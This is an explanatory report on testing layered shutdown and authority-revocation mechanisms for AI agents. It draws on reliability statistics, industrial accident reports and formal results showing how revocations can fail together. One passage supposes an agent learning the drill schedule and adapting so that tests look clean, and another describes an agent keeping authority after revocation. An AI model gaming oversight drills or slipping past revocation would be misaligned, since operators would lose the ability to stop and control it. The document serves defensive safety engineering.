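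For complementary layers, the component results are enough to support the claim that the set fails in at most 3% of stops. For redundant layers, they support only a limit of 1%, which one layer would achieve alone, although the true failure rate could be ten thousand times lower. An operator who installs redundant layers to reduce the failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a million has no evidence from component tests that the extra layers achieved this.

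In the retailer's case, the revocations of C's two delegations are complementary, meaning both must succeed for C to lose all its authority. If each fails in 1% of stops, C keeps some authority after at most 2% of stops.

More tests of single layers do not narrow these ranges, because each test shows only whether one layer worked on one occasion. A million tests of each layer could establish that it fails on almost exactly 1% of demands, but the results would be the same whether the layers failed together or on different occasions. Telling these cases apart requires observing how several layers respond to the same demand.

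Separate tests can reveal some shared faults if they are run close together. If the retailer tests termination and revocation on the same morning, an expired shared login makes both tests fail, and comparing the results reveals the link. But this only works for faults that are present during both tests. It would not reveal that both layers time out under the load of a real emergency, when a hundred agents have to stop at once.

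The ranges also hold only if each layer fails as often in combination as it does alone. If using one layer prevents another from working, the whole shutdown can fail every time even though each layer passes every component test. None of the formulas in this section cover failures caused by such interactions.

### Programs written separately that fail together

An operator might try to eliminate dependence between the layers, rather than measure it, by buying them from different companies. Software engineers developed a similar idea in the 1970s, called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the system can be far more reliable than any one of them.

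The idea of redundancy came from hardware, where it works well against wear. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this does not automatically hold for software. Software does not wear out, but a design fault is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. The benefit of redundancy therefore depends on whether different versions fail on different inputs.

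Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

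Six of the individual versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been about 126. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

The shared faults were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. This oversight caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. Shared teaching did not cause the coincidences, since versions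 from both universities were involved.

Supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that the versions came from a casual classroom exercise. They argued that the problem was too small, the testing too weak and the development process too loose, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also claimed that they had found very few identical faults in their own experiment.

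In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, lower than any failure rate published from the UCLA experiments. They also pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Their account is partisan, but their strongest evidence is a NASA experiment that one of their critics, John Kelly, had worked on. It ran 20 versions on 921,000 simulated inputs and also rejected independence.

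In Knight and Leveson's data, redundancy helped a great deal, but far less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The average group of three versions with majority voting failed on about 0.004% of inputs, so voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about seventeen. With independent failures, the individual rates imply that the group would have failed on only about 0.0001%. The experiment covered one small program, so neither the size of the improvement nor the size of the shortfall carries over to shutdown layers.

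Interest in the method has recently revived. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper to produce many versions of a program. Language models could also add a new coupling factor. If a single model writes the software for several shutdown layers, the same misunderstanding may appear in each layer, as it did across the students' programs.

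### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained such results in 1985 with a simple model. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input, define its difficulty as the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Suppose two teams work entirely separately, so that on any given input their failures are independent. The chance that both versions fail on a random input is nevertheless:

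(average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams that wrote them had no contact. One version's failure suggests that the input was hard, so the other version is more likely to have failed too.

In a combined shutdown, the "input" is the state of the system when the operator presses the button. Suppose one stop in ten is hard, perhaps because the agents are overloading the network, and each of two layers fails on 10% of hard stops and never otherwise. Each layer then fails on 1% of all stops. If the layers fail independently of each other on hard stops, both fail on 1% of those, or 0.1% of all stops. That is ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all stops. Component tests that technicians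 run when the system is quiet might not include any hard stops.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions built by different methods, which can be prone to fail on different inputs. The covariance between the two difficulties then replaces the variance, and it can be negative, which makes joint failure less likely than it would be under independence. For example, if process termination can fail only when the servers are overloaded, revocation can fail only when the identity service is unreachable, and these two conditions never coincide, the layers never fail together.

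Designers can get more useful advice from the model than simply to make the layers different. The layers should have trouble in different circumstances, and engineers can investigate this by examining what each layer needs from the network, the staff and other companies. But the model provides no numbers for a particular system, and estimating the covariance still requires observing both layers under the same conditions.

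### Claims that do not need independence

Littlewood and several colleagues have since looked for claims about two-channel systems that hold without assuming the channels fail independently. The best known, which he published with John Rushby in 2012, applies when one channel is so simple that it may contain no faults. Suppose channel A fails on 1% of demands, and there is a 5% chance that channel B has any design fault. In the worst case, a faulty B fails every time A does. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most 5% of 1%, or 0.05%.

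The multiplication is valid here because whether B contains a fault doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so hard demands cannot link it to A's failures. The 5% is the weak point, because someone has to justify it by analysing B's design, and a person who is too optimistic about B may be too optimistic about A for the same reasons. Xingyu Zhao, Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues (2017) relaxed the requirement from a perfect channel to a nearly perfect one, but their argument is more complicated.

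For the retailer, switching off C's server is the obvious candidate for channel B because it is much simpler than software that has to find and end the right processes. But the argument only covers paths that both layers can close, and switching off the server does not cancel the booking in the delivery company's queue, even if it works perfectly.

Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo (2013) started from the assessor's doubt about independence. Suppose two channels each fail on 1% of demands, and an assessor is 90% sure that they fail together no more often than independent channels would. For the remaining 10%, the assessor has to allow for the worst case, in which they always fail together. The probability that both fail on a given demand is then at most 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.0011. Nearly all of this comes from the assessor's doubt, much as shared causes dominated the two-valve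 calculation. Making either channel somewhat more reliable would help less than finding good evidence that their failures are unrelated.

In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) apply similar reasoning to how long software will run without failing. If there is a 90% chance that a program has no faults, there is at least a 90% chance that it will handle any number of demands without failing. Earlier failure-free operation can then support a prediction for the case where the program does have faults. The conclusion is modest, but it doesn't require an estimate of how many faults there are or where they are.

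### What failure-free combined tests support

A combined test avoids the problem of dependence between layers because it records whether the whole shutdown succeeded. The result includes the effects of shared causes of failure, difficult shutdown demands and interactions between layers, even if nobody anticipated them.

If a combined shutdown fails each test independently with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 59, this is just under 5%, so after 59 tests without a failure, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 5%. Claiming that it is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 tests without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed is about three divided by the failure probability the operator wants to rule out.

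"95% confidence" here means that a system with a failure probability of 5% or more would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 tests. It is not the probability that the system is good enough, which also depends on what the operator had reason to believe before the tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) presents a method for combining such beliefs with the test results. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method gives the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

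A few passed drills set only a loose upper limit on the failure probability. At 95% confidence, one pass shows only that the probability is below 95%, and ten passes without a failure show that it is below about 26%. An organisation that ran one drill a year would need 59 years without a failure to show that it is below 5%.

The same paper cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and David Wright about how to count tests after one fails and the fault is fixed. They found that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assume the repair changed nothing, than to start again from zero. A test plan that allows for one failure needs 93 tests instead of 59, or 473 instead of 299.

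Redundant layers fail together at most as often as any one of them fails alone. If the layers do not interfere with each other, 299 clean tests of a single layer therefore already show that the redundant set fails on less than 1% of demands. Running 299 clean combined tests gives the same figure. Confirming the 0.00013 calculated for two independent valves would take more than 22,000 clean tests. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extreme reliability required of life-critical systems, experiments cannot justify the assumption that software versions fail independently. For an AI operator, a few hundred combined tests are more useful for checking complementary layers and interactions than for proving that redundancy has made failure extremely rare.

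All these numbers are valid only if the tests are a random sample of the demands the system will face. Knight and Leveson generated their inputs to match what Boeing engineers considered realistic for the missile problem. For a shutdown, realistic tests would include busy periods, queued work, absent staff and broken network links about as often as they occur in real emergencies. Few real emergencies are available for estimating those frequencies.

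Leaving even an uncommon situation out of the tests can greatly weaken what the operator can conclude from them. Suppose one real stop in twenty happens under conditions that the tests never include. The tests provide no evidence about those stops, so all of them might fail. After 299 tests without a failure, the operator can claim only that fewer than about 6% of real stops fail, instead of the fewer than 1% it could claim if the tests covered all conditions.

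Software changes make the condition even harder to meet, since the result applies to the version the operator tested. If the retailer updates its harness every week and treats each update as a new system, it needs to run about 43 combined tests a day to complete 299 before the next update. It could automate the tests on a copy of the system, but then it has to show that the copy behaves like the original. It could also argue that a small update leaves most of the old evidence valid. That may well be true, but it is an engineering judgement that the 299 tests do not support. The provider might also change the model behind the agents even when the retailer changes nothing.

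A more serious problem is that an agent can adapt to the drills, whereas a valve behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. An agent might find the drill schedule in the company's calendar, or learn from experience that jobs it starts on Monday mornings get interrupted. Even without trying to resist shutdown, an agent that learned to finish its bookings before the Monday drill would make every drill easier, because the delivery queue would already be empty, while on a Thursday afternoon it would be full. The retailer could collect 299 clean results this way and learn almost nothing about how a stop would go on any other day.

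## Accident reports on shutdown functions in combination

Reliability formulas can allow for layers that fail together, but not for one layer that stops another from working. Accident reports describe both, as well as cases in which working layers compensated for broken ones and nobody noticed the fault. These reports are a biased sample, because investigators write them when something has gone wrong, and nobody counts the stops in which the same functions worked together without trouble. Four well-documented cases can therefore show that a kind of failure happens and how it happens, but not how often.

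### A manual trip that covered for an automatic one

In February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey twice failed to shut down automatically. Opening either of its two trip breakers would have dropped the control rods. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later analysis of the two events, describes two devices on each breaker that could open it. The undervoltage device acts when it loses current, and the shunt device acts when it receives current. The automatic protection system operated only the undervoltage devices, while the manual switch operated both kinds.

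The plant had been testing the two devices separately. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) reported the NRC staff's findings to the commissioners. Technicians tripped each breaker through its undervoltage device every two months, and through its shunt device more often. In August 1982, one of these tests found a faulty breaker at Unit 2. In January 1983, a Unit 2 breaker stayed closed during a real trip. The company blamed dirt and corrosion, and cleaned and lubricated the undervoltage devices on Unit 1's breakers too. On 20 February, both breakers opened properly in real trips.

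Two days later, Unit 1 was at 20% power when it lost part of its electrical supply and the water level in its steam generators fell. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The operators had already seen conditions at the plant getting worse and decided to trip it by hand. One of them accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back on. The manual trip still came only about three seconds after the automatic one should have, and the shunt devices opened the breakers.

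The company then investigated why the operators had tripped the reactor by hand, but missed that the breakers had failed. It restarted the reactor. On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed again, and this time the operators took 25 seconds to trip the reactor by hand. They took about half an hour to realise that the protection system had failed. An NRC team arrived the next day. The company re-examined the computer printout from 22 February and found the first failure only after the team asked questions.

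The manual trip hid the first failure for four days, but only because nobody studied the records. The printout contained the sequence of events, but the plant had no formal procedure for reviewing it after a trip. The operators had also cleared the alarm panel without noting what had called for the trip. If the breakers had worked on 25 February, the earlier failure might never have entered any statistics, which is another reason not to estimate failure rates from accident reports.

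The breakers' behaviour also conflicts with the standard formula for hidden faults, which assumes that a fault stays in place until a test finds it. They worked on 20 February and failed on 22 February, so a test on the 20th would probably have passed. Dircks reports that the NRC's staff and consultants mainly blamed wear, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. Nobody had done preventive maintenance on the breakers since their installation. The plant also operated them more often than their designers intended, which may have contributed. When the company proposed weekly shunt tests after the accident, the NRC staff objected that the tests would cause more wear.

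Before restarting Unit 1, the company agreed to test the undervoltage devices, the shunt devices and the manual switches in three separate tests. It had first proposed a single new procedure that would test all three independently. After discussions with the NRC, it chose three existing procedures that technicians had used successfully. Technicians would run these procedures immediately before each startup, unless they had done so in the previous 24 hours.

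In July 1983, the NRC extended the lessons to other plants in Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*. ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance in which the reactor doesn't trip as it should. The NRC asked plants to analyse every unplanned shutdown before restarting, to find out whether the safety equipment had worked. It also called for the automatic signal to operate the shunt devices in reactors that use such breakers.

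According to NRC's *Issue 75*, a summary of the resulting requirements, all plants also had to test their different trip devices independently. Salem already did this, but the new automatic shunt trip made it more important. When the automatic signal operates both devices, a successful automatic trip shows only that at least one of them works, as was already true of a successful manual trip. The added redundancy can therefore mask a fault in one device, so it needs to be accompanied by independent tests.

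Separate tests also help operators decide what to do after finding a fault. The NRC's *Technical Specifications for Generic Letter 83-28, Items 4.3 and 4.4* notes that the test that finds one device broken also confirms that the other works. The NRC therefore allowed operators to keep a plant running for up to 48 hours while they repaired the broken device. A test that operated both devices at once could not justify this, because it would not have revealed the fault.

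According to an NRC meeting record, W. Kerr asked the agency's task force on Salem how adding a different trip system would help if poor maintenance and poor management had caused the failure. His question was reasonable, because a badly run plant can neglect two kinds of device as easily as one. The generic letter partly addressed this concern by also covering maintenance and the review of trips.

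The retailer's equivalent of the Salem printout would be a log of when each layer took effect. If the operator sends C a stop message and ends its process three seconds later, a record of only "stopped" doesn't show whether the message worked. The retailer needs to check the log after every real stop, including those that seemed to go well.

### Two coils that worked alone and failed together

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 2* (2014) explains in detail why the rig's blowout preventer failed to seal the well.

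The preventer's blind shear ram cuts the drill pipe and seals the hole. The crew could close it by hand or through the emergency disconnect sequence. The deadman would close it automatically if power, signals and hydraulic supply were lost, and the autoshear or an underwater robot could also close it.

The preventer had two control pods, blue and yellow, each with two computers. Any one of the four computers should have been enough to trigger the deadman. In each pod, a valve sent hydraulic fluid to the ram, and each computer had its own wire coil, strong enough to open the valve alone. But someone had wired the yellow pod's valve wrongly, so the two coils' magnetic fields opposed each other.

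| Coils switched on | Correctly wired valve | Yellow pod's valve |
|---|---|---|
| First coil only | Opens | Opens |
| Second coil only | Opens | Opens |
| Both | Opens | Stays closed |

Each coil would have passed if tested separately, even though the valve stayed closed in normal emergency operation, when both computers act at once. The manufacturer, Cameron, required technicians to test the coils separately and then together, and the last step would have revealed the fault. CSB found no record that anyone had carried out this test on the valve.

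The blue pod had a different wiring fault. CSB believes the fault made the pod register a loss of power and communications from the rig even though both were still working. The pod then switched to its own battery and waited for the hydraulic pressure to fail as well. By the day of the accident, the battery was too weak to open the pod's valves.

In CSB's reconstruction, the deadman moved the ram because two faults in the yellow pod cancelled out. The blue pod was dead and the yellow pod's valve was miswired, so the deadman should have failed completely. But the battery of one of the yellow pod's computers had probably failed too, so only one of the valve's coils received power. Nothing opposed that coil, and the valve opened. Replacing the battery without checking the valve would have disabled the deadman.

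The evidence for this cancellation is indirect. When investigators ran the yellow pod's deadman sequence after the accident, it worked three times, with a delay the first time. CSB infers that the weak battery died during that first run, which allowed the valve to open. The board then tested a similar valve with incorrect wiring and found that it opened when one of its two power sources failed. Since batteries perform worse in the cold, the board concluded that the weak battery had probably already failed on the seabed.

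Part of the dispute over the valve came from the test equipment. Investigators first believed that a switch let them power either one coil or both. Later checks showed that the switch worked in reverse, powering both coils when they selected one, and only one when they selected both. Earlier reports had therefore concluded that the miswired valve could open with both coils on. CSB also found a second valve in the yellow pod with the same fault. The crew had used that valve in ordinary drilling without reporting a problem, so it is not entirely clear how the fault affects a valve in service.

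### What the Macondo tests could have found

At the time of the accident, neither US regulations nor the industry's recommended practice required crews to test the deadman. Weekly tests covered the blind shear ram, but crews could use its low-pressure function, which is enough to close the ram when no pipe is in the way. The emergency systems used a high-pressure function with its own valve, and the rules did not require crews to test that function. A crew could confirm every week that the ram closed without using the valve needed to close it in an emergency.

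The regulator introduced deadman tests after the accident. The industry's revised standard said that crews should run them by cutting the electrical power and hydraulic supply. The CSB objected in 2014 that this would not show whether all four computers had worked or only one. With a fresh battery in the blue pod, the Deepwater Horizon's preventer could have passed such a test on deck, despite the wiring faults in both pods. The board criticised the industry for relying on a test of the whole system instead of testing each deadman control system independently.

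Cameron's factory procedure tests each computer separately in two sequences. Technicians first cut power and communications, wait to confirm that nothing happens, and then remove the hydraulic pressure. They repeat the test in the opposite order. The blue pod's wiring fault would have shown up in the first sequence, because the deadman would have started before the hydraulic pressure was removed.

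However, testing one computer at a time would miss the yellow pod's fault, because each computer powers one coil and the valve would open for either computer alone. To expose the fault, technicians have to switch off the blue pod and run both of the yellow pod's computers together. Even this test would pass if one of those computers had a flat battery. To catch faults like those at Macondo, technicians therefore need to test each coil, both coils of a valve together, each pod and the complete preventer. They also need to check the batteries, because a flat battery can hide a fault in the valve.

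### A closed ram that spoiled the next cut

The deadman probably fired, but the well stayed open. At about 9:43 p.m., the crew had closed an annular preventer, which failed to seal. About four minutes later, they closed at least one pipe ram, which sealed the space around the drill pipe and stopped the flow. Explosions followed two minutes later and probably triggered the deadman.

By then, the drill pipe had bent away from the centre of the preventer. CSB attributes this to the pipe ram having closed successfully. The closed ram held back the well's pressure outside the pipe but not inside it, so above the ram the pressure was much higher inside the pipe than outside. No pipe is perfectly straight, and a large enough pressure difference makes a slight bend worse until the pipe buckles.

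The blind shear ram could cut only a centred pipe. Part of the bent pipe lay outside the blades, so the ram squeezed it instead of cutting it, and could not close fully. It also punctured the pipe, which let oil and gas flow again minutes after the pipe ram had stopped them. On this account, the pipe ram created the conditions for the blind shear ram's failure by successfully stopping the flow.

Testing each ram separately would not have revealed the buckling. Crews usually test shear rams without pipe in the hole, because cutting pipe can damage the blades, and even a test with a centred pipe would have missed the problem. A realistic test would have had to close the pipe ram against high pressure and then cut the pipe. That sequence is far easier to simulate on a computer than to do on a working well. CSB recommends that operators check their equipment and procedures for this kind of buckling,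 since it can occur with other makes of preventer too.

CSB calls its sequence the most likely one but admits that the sequence contradicts earlier published accounts. It cannot rule out that the shear ram first closed two days later, when an underwater robot triggered the autoshear. Other investigators blamed the bending on the flow from the well or on forces pushing on the ends of the pipe. The evidence for the off-centre pipe and the wiring faults is stronger, because investigators found them in the recovered equipment. The roles of the pipe ram and the flat battery depend more on CSB's reconstruction.

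The retailer could have a similar problem even if every component worked. Suppose the delivery company accepts cancellations only from the account that made the booking. The operator can cancel the booking and then revoke C's access to that account, but if the operator revokes access first, nobody can cancel the queued job. Separate tests of revocation and cancellation would pass whichever order the operator uses.

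### One burst engine and both controls of another

On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in the second engine of Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 flying from Singapore to Sydney. Fragments tore through the left wing and cut wiring, but the crew brought the aircraft back to Singapore. On the ground, they could not shut down the first engine, the outer one on the same wing. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its final report on the accident in 2013.

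The first engine had not failed. The crew could normally stop it with its master switch, or cut off its fuel with its fire switch. Debris from the second engine had damaged the wiring that both controls relied on, so neither worked. Fuel was also leaking near hot brakes, and the running engine made it more dangerous for the passengers to leave. Firefighters stopped the engine about three hours after landing by pumping foam into its intake.

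Few shutdown functions are used as routinely as an aircraft's master switches, which pilots use to stop the engines after each flight. This routine use showed that the switch, wiring and valves worked when the aircraft was intact, but not how an engine bursting nearby would affect them.

Aircraft designers plan for engine discs bursting. They analyse where fragments could go, because nobody would burst an engine on a complete airliner to test every possible path, and they route important wires apart. After the accident, the bureau recommended that the European and US aviation regulators use what was learned from the damage to improve their guidance on limiting the effects of such failures. The direct lesson was about how to analyse shared paths, and testing the switches more often would not have helped.

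An AI operator can damage such paths more cheaply by using a copy of the system. The retailer could disable the administrator login or overload the servers, then try each remaining layer. The test conditions should reflect the emergency being tested for. For example, if C has been changing accounts without permission, the test should cover the possibility that it has changed the account the operator needs to stop it.

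### A local safeguard that disconnected every site

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 shows what can happen when a protective response operates everywhere at once, although it was not an attempted shutdown. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, published a first-hand account the next day, *More details about the October 4 outage*. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects Facebook's data centres, and accidentally took down all its connections. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it.

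Facebook also had smaller sites with servers for the domain name system (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. These sites announced to the rest of the internet how to reach them. If a site lost contact with the data centres, it withdrew its announcement so that traffic would go elsewhere. This is sensible when other sites still have good connections.

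With the backbone down, every site lost contact and withdrew its announcement. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody could reach them, so people could not reach Facebook's services even through sites whose internet connections still worked. A test at one site would have shown the safeguard working correctly. The problem arose because all the sites applied the same rule to the same event, which left no site to take over.

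The failure also slowed recovery. Engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network or the separate emergency network, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they needed to investigate. The company sent people to the sites, where physical security and protected equipment delayed them further. The outage lasted about six hours. Janardhan argued that the better daily security from these protections was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure.

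Facebook had already been running large combined tests called "storm" drills, in which engineers took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline and checked how the rest coped. Janardhan credited this experience with helping the company bring its services back without overloading them. But no drill had simulated the loss of the whole backbone, the failure that affected all the sites, and he said the company would look for ways to simulate it.

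Network isolation could cause the same difficulty for the retailer. Isolation passes its component test if it blocks all traffic to and from the rented servers. But the operator may need that network to end C's process, and the identity service may need it to send C notice that its delegations are void. If the network staff act first, they can cut off these two layers, even though both passed their tests while the network was up. C then keeps running on the isolated server, with permissions it still treats as valid, and can resume work when someone reconnects the network.

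## Formal results on revoking an AI agent's authority

Revocations can fail together even when each one works correctly on its own, unlike the shutdown functions in the accident reports, which failed together because something was damaged, miswired or cut off. Suppose the retailer's identity service handles each individual revocation correctly, its notices always arrive, and C obeys them at once. The service can still withdraw both of C's delegations and leave C with its authority, because the effect of withdrawing two delegations is not the sum of their separate effects.

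Liu and colleagues prove this in *VERA*, the paper behind the running example. *VERA* and the related work on revocation are preprints from August and September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them. The central counterexamples are short enough to check by hand, but the longer proofs and the software tests deserve more caution.

### Which agents lose their authority

Liu and colleagues draw the system as a graph. Each agent is a point, and each delegation is an arrow from the agent that gives authority to the one that receives it. The arrows start from one or more roots, whose authority everyone accepts without further proof, and they never form a loop. In the running example, the retailer is the root, with arrows to A and B, and both A and B have arrows to C.

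An agent has authority as long as at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a root. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that have such a path in graph G, and let G − e be the same graph without delegation e. If the retailer withdraws e, the agents that should lose their authority are:

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G − e)

The backslash means "except", so T(e) contains the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. These are the agents whose every path ran through e, since an agent with even one path that avoided e keeps its authority. A program can find T(e) by tracing the paths twice, with and without e. The *VERA* prototype did this in about two milliseconds on generated graphs of 2,000 agents.

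Withdrawing the delegation from A to C should not stop any agent, since C still has authority through B. Some revocation mechanisms, such as a tree cascade, would stop C anyway. A tree cascade removes authority from the agent that received the withdrawn delegation and from every agent further down, which is correct only if each agent has a single source of authority. Here it would cause over-revocation, meaning that an agent loses authority it should have kept. The retailer's attempt to stop reordering stock would leave its customers unable to return their purchases.

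Over-revocation interrupts legitimate work. The opposite error, under-revocation, leaves an agent with authority it should have lost, so the agent can still act after the operator has tried to stop it. Suppose C has passed part of its work to D, an agent that the delivery company runs. If C loses both its delegations, D should lose its authority too, but a cascade that covers only the retailer's own systems stops at C and leaves D's authority in place.

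### Why single revocations do not add up

Now suppose the retailer withdraws both of C's delegations. C should lose its authority, because no path to it remains. But T(A→C) and T(B→C) are both empty, because withdrawing either delegation alone leaves C with a path through the other agent. A service that computes the two sets separately and stops every agent in either one therefore stops no agents.

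Adding up the effects of separate withdrawals may stop too few agents but never too many. Removing arrows from a graph can destroy paths but cannot create them, so any agent that loses its authority through a single withdrawal also loses it when that withdrawal is part of a larger batch.

| Delegations withdrawn | Who should stop | Single effects added up | Tree cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→C | Nobody | Nobody | C |
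| B→C | Nobody | Nobody | C |
| Both | C | Nobody | C |

Component tests would mislead the retailer about both mechanisms in the table. Suppose a tester withdraws A→C, restores it, and then withdraws B→C. C should carry on each time, and it does under the service that adds up single effects, so that service passes both tests. Repeating the tests would not reveal that the service fails when the retailer withdraws both delegations. The tree cascade fails both component tests but passes the combined one.

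The earlier limit of 2% on the chance that C keeps some authority depended on the assumption that two successful revocations would remove all of it. With this fault, C keeps some authority even when both revocations succeed, so making each one more reliable would not prevent this.

A programmer who knows about the problem can easily avoid it. The service can calculate the effect of the whole batch at once, or remove A→C from the graph before calculating the effect of removing B→C. The error arises when both calculations start from the same original graph, for instance when two servers handle the requests simultaneously. Liu and colleagues note that revocation software often processes requests independently, and that an operator is most likely to withdraw several delegations together when responding to an incident or a stolen key.

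Testing delegations in pairs would not be enough. If a third agent also delegated to C, C should keep running after any two of the three delegations are withdrawn, so only withdrawing all three would test whether it stops. The number of combinations doubles with each added delegation, so a large system has too many to test. But calculating the correct outcome for each combination takes milliseconds, so it is more practical to check the calculation method and the delegation graph, then test a sample of combinations that includes withdrawing every delegation.

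If the retailer just wants C to stop, it can also revoke C itself, which removes all of C's authority regardless of who granted it. Liu and colleagues consider this appropriate when someone has stolen an agent's key. It removes too much authority when the aim is to end one business relationship, and it does not by itself deal with D.

The result also depends on the rule that an agent needs only one source of authority. If C needed approval from both A and B, withdrawing either approval would stop it, and adding up the effects of the single revocations would correctly predict their combined effect. An operator therefore has to know which rule each agent follows to predict what a batch of revocations will do.

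### How often the errors arise

Liu and colleagues used 200 random graphs of 80 agents to test how often adding up fails. Many agents in these graphs had more than one source of authority. For 39,991 sets of two to four delegations that led to the same agent, they compared the sum of the effects of revoking each delegation alone with the effect of revoking the whole set. The sum left out at least one agent in 21.25% of the sets, averaged over the graphs, and it never left out more than five. The researchers chose sets in which the problem could arise, so this is not an estimate for revocations in general.

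The researchers found the same pattern in software that other people had written. They collected applications from public code that used LangGraph, a framework in which programmers build an agent system as a graph of connected steps. Eighteen of the graphs had no loops and could be analysed directly. These contained 33 pairs of alternative delegations, and for eight of the pairs the individual effects did not add up to the joint effect.

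The main study in *VERA* replayed single withdrawals of authority on agent workflows that the researchers ran themselves. They ran seven fixed workflows and 18 variants of a customer-support workflow 20 times each, producing 500 traces and 2,000 recorded delegations. The repeats behaved identically, so for most purposes the sample size is 25. In 13 of the 25 workflows, at least one agent had more than one source of authority, and in eight of them, agents controlled by different organisations shared an agent.

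The researchers then withdrew 1,960 delegations, one at a time. The tree cascade stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases. It wrongly stopped a shared agent in all 320 cases where that agent still had another source of authority. A cascade limited to one organisation's systems was right in 49.0% of cases, but missed at least one agent in each of the 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another organisation.

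The method based on T(e) was right in all 1,960 cases, as expected, since T(e) defines the right answer. The comparison is more informative about the cascades. The error rates depend on the workflows the researchers chose to build, and they do not claim to know how common shared agents are in companies' live systems.

### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

To calculate T(e), the identity service needs the complete graph of delegations, but many systems only keep a list of current permissions. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show in *ResidualAuth* that such a list is not enough to predict the effect of a revocation. In their example, an agent schedules a data export, and the organisation later revokes its grant to the agent's manager. The export should go ahead only if the agent also holds a grant that does not depend on the manager. Before the revocation, the agent has the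 same permissions with or without that independent grant, so the list does not show whether the export should go ahead.

Suppose that during a trial last year someone at the retailer authorised C directly and then forgot about it. C is allowed to book deliveries with or without this extra grant. A map of which agents can receive authority from which others also looks the same either way, because the retailer could already reach C through A or B. If the retailer withdraws A→C and B→C together, C stops unless the forgotten grant exists. Checking C's permissions beforehand would not reveal the grant, and neither would withdrawing only one of the two delegations.

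The number of such look-alikes grows very fast with the number of agents. If N agents form a chain below the root, each authorised by the one before, there are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts that skip one or more links. Adding any of them leaves the map unchanged because the later agents were already reachable. But each shortcut can determine whether an agent keeps its authority after the other arrows leading to that agent are removed. At least 2^(N(N − 1)/2) different systems therefore look the same now but respond differently to some later series of revocations. That is eight systems for three agents and about 35 trillion for ten.

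Recording the difference takes just one bit per possible shortcut, or 45 bits for ten agents. The information is missing only because software that reports current access does not need it.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether four language models could work out the correct decision after a revocation from short extracts of the grant history. The cases came in pairs with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers. With the extracts alone, the models got both cases right in at most two of 16 pairs. When they also received the correct decision from a trusted source, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. This is a reason for the retailer to let the identity service decide whether C may act, instead of relying on what C's model remembers about who authorised it.

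### A stop that looks complete

A complete graph shows which agents have authority, but not which actions they have already used it to start. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a stop in which every confirmation is true but the unwanted action still happens. To fit their case to the running example, suppose the retailer's purchasing department authorises A and its customer service department authorises B, so each department can withdraw its authority separately. C placed the booking in the delivery company's queue on A's behalf, and the retailer now wants to stop everything that A started.

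The operator cancels A's task and receives a confirmation. The identity service revokes A's token, the piece of data that A presented to prove its authority. A's process exits. Overnight, the delivery company's software takes the booking from the queue and sends a lorry.

Each observation was accurate but covered less than the operator needed. The confirmation meant the task service had accepted a request to cancel. In MCP and A2A, two widely used protocols that connect agents to tools and to other agents, cancellation is cooperative and does not guarantee that the underlying work has stopped. The delivery company had accepted the booking before the identity service revoked the token. The exit ended only A's own process. Khan has measured similar faults in real agent frameworks.

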